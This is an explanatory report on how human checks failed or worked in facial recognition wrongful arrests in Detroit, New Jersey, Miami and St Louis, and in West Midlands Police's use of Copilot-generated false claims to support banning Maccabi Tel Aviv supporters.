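Police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020 and held him for 30 hours, the Detroit Metro Times reported. He repeatedly told detectives that he was not the man in the picture, and by then they could compare his face with it themselves.

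The examiner, the detective, the magistrate and the officers who questioned Williams could each have stopped the case. But according to the lawsuit, the city had no facial recognition policy at the time, so no local rule required a supervisor to check the match.

Detroit's civilian Board of Police Commissioners approved a first policy in 2019 that required an analyst to verify each match and a supervisor to approve the verification, and barred officers from arresting anyone on a match alone. In February 2023, police still wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after another false match. She was eight months pregnant, and the real carjacker had not been visibly pregnant, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Someone who compared Woodruff with the description of the carjacker could have noticed this, but a supervisor who compared only two faces could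 not.

In June 2024, Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 and agreed to stricter rules, without admitting liability. The table compares his case with those rules, which are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

| Stage | Williams's case | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Shoplifting | Only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion |
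| Choice of match | One examiner chose Williams from hundreds of candidates | Two examiners and a supervisor must sign |
| Line-up | The witness had seen only the video | The witness must have seen the suspect in person, and a supervisor must first confirm that there is independent evidence |
| Arrest or warrant request | Police had the match and the line-up | Police need further independent evidence and written approval from two commanding officers |

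The limit on offences alone would have prevented the search for Williams. For the crimes that still qualify, the requirement for independent evidence probably matters most. Philip Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, told Michigan Public that showing a witness a photograph from a face search creates a "rigged lineup", because the software has already picked someone who looks like the suspect. The new rules bar police from arresting someone based only on a match and a line-up identification.

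The commanding officers must approve every arrest or warrant request that follows a facial recognition lead, however confident the examiners are. They can check whether the file contains fingerprints, phone records or other evidence without being good at comparing faces. This is a better use of their authority than asking them for another opinion on the photographs.

The check on the match itself is weaker. The officer who runs a photo line-up must not know which person is the suspect, but the rules don't bar the second examiner from knowing the first examiner's choice. In a firearms study described earlier, reviewers disagreed much less often when they knew the first conclusion.

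The lead report must list anything that makes the image less reliable, such as poor light or a covered face, and the number of other photographs of the same person in the database. If the software returned one picture of a man but missed four others, a detective would have reason to doubt the match. Officers must attach the report to any warrant request, so a magistrate would see these warnings too.

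The court can enforce the settlement for four years. During that time, the police may not propose reducing the number of supervisors who must approve an arrest. An officer who breaks the facial recognition rules faces dismissal.

### What Detroit has reported since

Detroit police made 28 facial recognition searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit. The 2025 figure was 91% lower than the 2023 figure, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department says the new rules led to the decrease. Only one of the nine searches produced a lead, and the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists no policy violations for the year to 28 December. In 2020, about 69 of 115 requests produced a possible match.

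The fall in searches has almost certainly reduced the risk of another wrongful arrest, since police can't arrest someone on a false match if they never run the search. It may also have left some violent crimes unsolved, but no published figure shows how many.

The record provides much less evidence of how well the reviewers do their job. For the eight searches that produced no lead, the report doesn't show whether the software found nobody suitable or an examiner or supervisor rejected a candidate. The commanding officers could have reviewed at most one arrest request from the 2025 searches, so even if they made no mistakes that year, that would be weak evidence that they refuse bad requests.

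Officers may also have moved some searches to the Michigan State Police, which runs searches for local forces. Detroit says its reports to the board include these searches. BridgeDetroit asked for the state's count, was quoted $1,000 for the records and narrowed its request. It was still waiting when it published its article in April 2026.

The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023. Auditors had to look for independent evidence in each case, and the department had to tell prosecutors about any arrest that lacked it. The audit could reveal wrongful arrests that never led to a lawsuit. The department said it had completed the audit, but it did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings. It also said it had no data on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest or conviction.

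### Arrests with no other evidence

The Washington Post looked for the same problem in other cities. It identified 75 police departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records from 17 were too vague to show whether officers had corroborated the matches. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most of these cases, the department's own policy required officers to find such evidence.

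The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments that made at least one unsupported arrest, so it isn't the share of arrests that were unsupported. Not everyone arrested was innocent, either. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and one person pleaded guilty to theft. But the investigation does show that a written rule on corroboration often failed to stop an arrest, and one police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

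The Post found that police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after a face match, seven of them black. Two of the cases show why checking the face again may not be enough.

In 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks after a face match, although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. That evidence was already available and should have overridden the match. Requiring a supervisor to read the forensic results before an arrest might have prevented the error, but getting a second opinion on the photograph might not have.

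In July 2024, police in Miami arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, and he spent three days in custody. Facial recognition software had correctly identified him in a bank's video, but the bank's investigator had sent police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a genuine $1,500 cheque at the same branch on the same day. Even an expert face examiner would have confirmed the match, because it was correct. His lawyer said police could have found the mistake by checking the time of the transaction or his bank account.

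### West Midlands Police and a match that never took place

The wrongful arrests mostly involved detectives and examiners. In the West Midlands, false chatbot output reached the chief constable, who then gave Parliament the wrong explanation for it.

Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city's safety advisory group, which advises the council on safety at sports grounds, had to consider whether Maccabi supporters should attend. The police initially planned to accommodate them but changed their position after speaking to Dutch officers about disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024.

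On 16 October, the group advised banning the visiting supporters. After strong public criticism, it met again on 24 October to reconsider. In a report for this meeting, the police wrote that Maccabi had played West Ham United in November 2023, but the two clubs had not played each other. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Andy Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, reported that an interviewee told inspectors the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and was a "hallucination".

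The false West Ham fixture cannot have caused the original ban, because it reached the group eight days after the ban. In an update on its misconduct investigation, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog, said as part of an allegation that the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the ban (IOPC, 2026). But the dates fit only the later decision to keep the ban.

Earlier AI output may have contributed to the ban as well. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that some false claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, including some in a letter the police sent to the group's chair on 10 October. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's errors in their 16 October briefing, but that the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

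Several people and bodies had a chance to find the errors:

| Reviewer | What they could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Police commanders planning the match | Official Dutch reports | They put false or exaggerated claims in writing |
| The force's intelligence unit | The sources for the report | Some material never went through the unit |
| The most senior level of the force | The finished report | It apparently approved the report |
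| Safety advisory group | Police briefings and public accounts of Amsterdam | It asked for clearer reasons but accepted the recommendation |
| Police and crime commissioner | Police briefings and a Dutch inspectorate report | He said he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence |
| Home Affairs Committee | Documents and witnesses | It received two wrong denials about AI, then a correction |

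The involvement of senior officers did not help, largely because they relied on work that nobody had properly checked. The officer in charge of intelligence for the operation had no part in preparing the 24 October report. Anyone reviewing the report could have found the West Ham error by looking up the fixture.

The error also supported the force's case. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the police assessment of Maccabi supporters. For example, the police report said that supporters had thrown members of the public into a river, but according to Dutch police and the official reports, one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal. The force had assessed those reports, so it already had evidence against its claim.

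AI accounted for only some of the report's errors. Cooke listed eight inaccurate or exaggerated statements and attributed only the West Ham match to Copilot. The committee linked Copilot to some of the claims about Amsterdam, but others came from people. The former chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted that the report's figure of 5,000 Dutch officers was a "professional assumption", a kind of mistake that a ban on Copilot would not have prevented.

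The advisory group tried to challenge the police. On 9 October, its chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale", and the police replied with the inaccurate letter. Before the meeting on 24 October, the chair asked for information robust enough to rely on, and received the report with the fictitious match. These requests for more justification produced more detail but worse evidence. Asking for the source of each important claim would probably have worked better.

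The seniority of the police may have made a challenge harder. Cooke noted that the force sent an unusually large and senior delegation to the meetings. He found that it argued so strongly for the ban that the group's members had little or no option but to accept it. The committee placed more responsibility on the group, because the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record.

### How the chief constable repeated the error

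On 1 December 2025, the Home Affairs Committee asked Guildford about the West Ham match. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that the information came from an AI search. On 6 January, he told MPs that the force did not use AI and that it came from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January.

The committee found that nobody had told Guildford about Copilot before he gave evidence in January, so it accepted that he had not intentionally misled MPs. But others in the force had disclosed its use by then, and after the December hearing he had a specific reason to ask them. The committee called his failure to do so "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

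Outsiders did more to expose the errors. Journalists at The Sunday Times compared the police report with what Dutch officers told them, and inspectors interviewed people below the chief constable. Both groups, which had no role in approving the report, went to the sources instead of relying on the force's summary.

No threshold clearly required the advisory group to send such a sensitive decision to a higher body. The police did have a threshold defined in words: national guidance tells forces to declare a "critical incident" in some situations that threaten public confidence. Cooke found that the force went against this guidance by not declaring one. A declaration should have brought a more rigorous approach and involved the police and crime commissioner more closely. But the commissioner's evidence to MPs gives reason to doubt that his closer involvement would have helped. He quoted at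 length from a Dutch report that contradicted the police account, and in the same session defended the chief constable's confidence in that account.

The Home Affairs Committee asked the government to consider an escalation process for advisory groups when a decision has wider community or political consequences. The government agreed to explore stronger guidance, according to the committee's *4th Special Report* (2026). *Safety Advisory Groups (SAGs) update* (Crabb, 2026) lists an escalation process among the planned changes. In its final report, in September, the inspectorate also said that chief constables should put quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence and that group members should declare any use of AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

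A declaration would give a senior officer a reason to check a claim, but it depends on the person who used the AI tool. The watchdog alleges that a member of staff took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It is also investigating Guildford, who has retired, and three officers. As of the watchdog's August update, none of the five had faced a misconduct hearing over the allegations.

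### A judge who stopped a prosecution

In St Louis, Missouri, a judge stopped a case built on a doubtful face match, but only after the suspect had spent 16 months in jail. Two men had attacked a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform. A detective, Matthew Shute, tried other ways to find them before using facial recognition software to search a database of custody photographs. The image he used showed a man in a hood and surgical mask, although the software's manual called for a high-quality picture. The software returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the scene.

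The Post's account gives several points at which someone could have stopped the case:

1. Shute could have rejected the image as too poor to search or treated the result as too weak to pursue. The local policy warned that officers should not use a result as the sole basis for a decision.
2. In August 2021, officers showed Feldman six photographs. He had a brain injury from the attack and said he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's picture in the discard pile and pointed to another man, but after prompting from a second detective he chose Gatlin.
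3. Police filed a complaint saying that Gatlin "has been identified", without explaining how. They had no evidence except Feldman's statement.
4. Gatlin's public defender, Brooke Lima, noticed facial recognition in the police report and challenged the identification. During a deposition, an officer mentioned a body-camera recording of the photo line-up, which the defence then obtained.
5. Judge Brian May watched the recording at a hearing in February 2024 and immediately ruled that the identification could not be used in court. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following month.

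May succeeded because of the conditions of his review, and his ability to recognise faces had little to do with it. He saw the recording instead of a one-line summary, and a defence lawyer had a strong reason to look for faults in it. He could also exclude the evidence, whereas an adviser could only have expressed concern. His legal question was fairly narrow, namely whether the police had conducted the line-up fairly.

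At the hearing, Shute agreed that his steps were not a reliable way to identify a suspect. A supervisor could have asked him before the arrest whether they were reliable. St Louis County police say they now require a supervisor to review cases in which facial recognition helps lead to an arrest, but it is unclear from the Post's reporting whether a supervisor reviewed this one.

Escalation only partly succeeded here. May kept the identification from reaching trial, but Gatlin had already spent time in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release and had to go back. The outcome also depended on a recording that the prosecutor had overlooked, although a police report mentioned it. Without the recording, May might have had to choose between Feldman's signed statement and Gatlin's denial.

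### Why successful overrides rarely come to light

A case report can explain how a check failed and suggest a repair. Vernau's arrest, for example, shows that an accurate face match can still lead police to the wrong person, but a single case cannot show how often this happens or whether the proposed repair would prevent more harm than it causes.

The ACLU knew of at least 14 wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States by the time of BridgeDetroit's report. The count is a minimum because police often don't disclose that they used the technology. The Post found that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure. Innocent people who plead guilty may never appear in the count either. Dividing 14 by the number of searches would therefore give a misleadingly low error rate, even if anyone knew how many searches police had made.

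The cause of an error can also be disputed. In a later Detroit case, a woman named Crutchfield said police told her that facial recognition had matched her to a suspect. The police denied using it, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest*. There is not enough public evidence to decide whether to count the case as a software error.

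Hindsight can also distort case reports. An investigator who knows that an arrest was wrong will look for the warnings that officers missed, but similar warnings may have been present in many cases where officers arrested the right person. To find out which warnings are useful, an auditor would have to review both kinds of case without knowing which arrests were wrong.

Successful overrides are harder to find because often nothing happens afterwards. If a commander in Detroit refuses to approve an arrest, the suspect may never learn that the police considered it, so there is no lawsuit and probably no news story. Because of the selective labels problem, the commander may never learn whether the refusal was right. Showing convincingly that an override succeeded would require a record of the first officer's decision and the refusal, and good later evidence that someone else committed the crime.

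Detroit already has a form that could provide part of this record. On it, two commanding officers must each tick "approved" or "denied" before an arrest or warrant request. The department's weekly reports count searches and leads but not these decisions. If the department published the number of denials and later checked what happened in those cases, the public could begin to see which overrides had protected an innocent person and which had let a suspect go.
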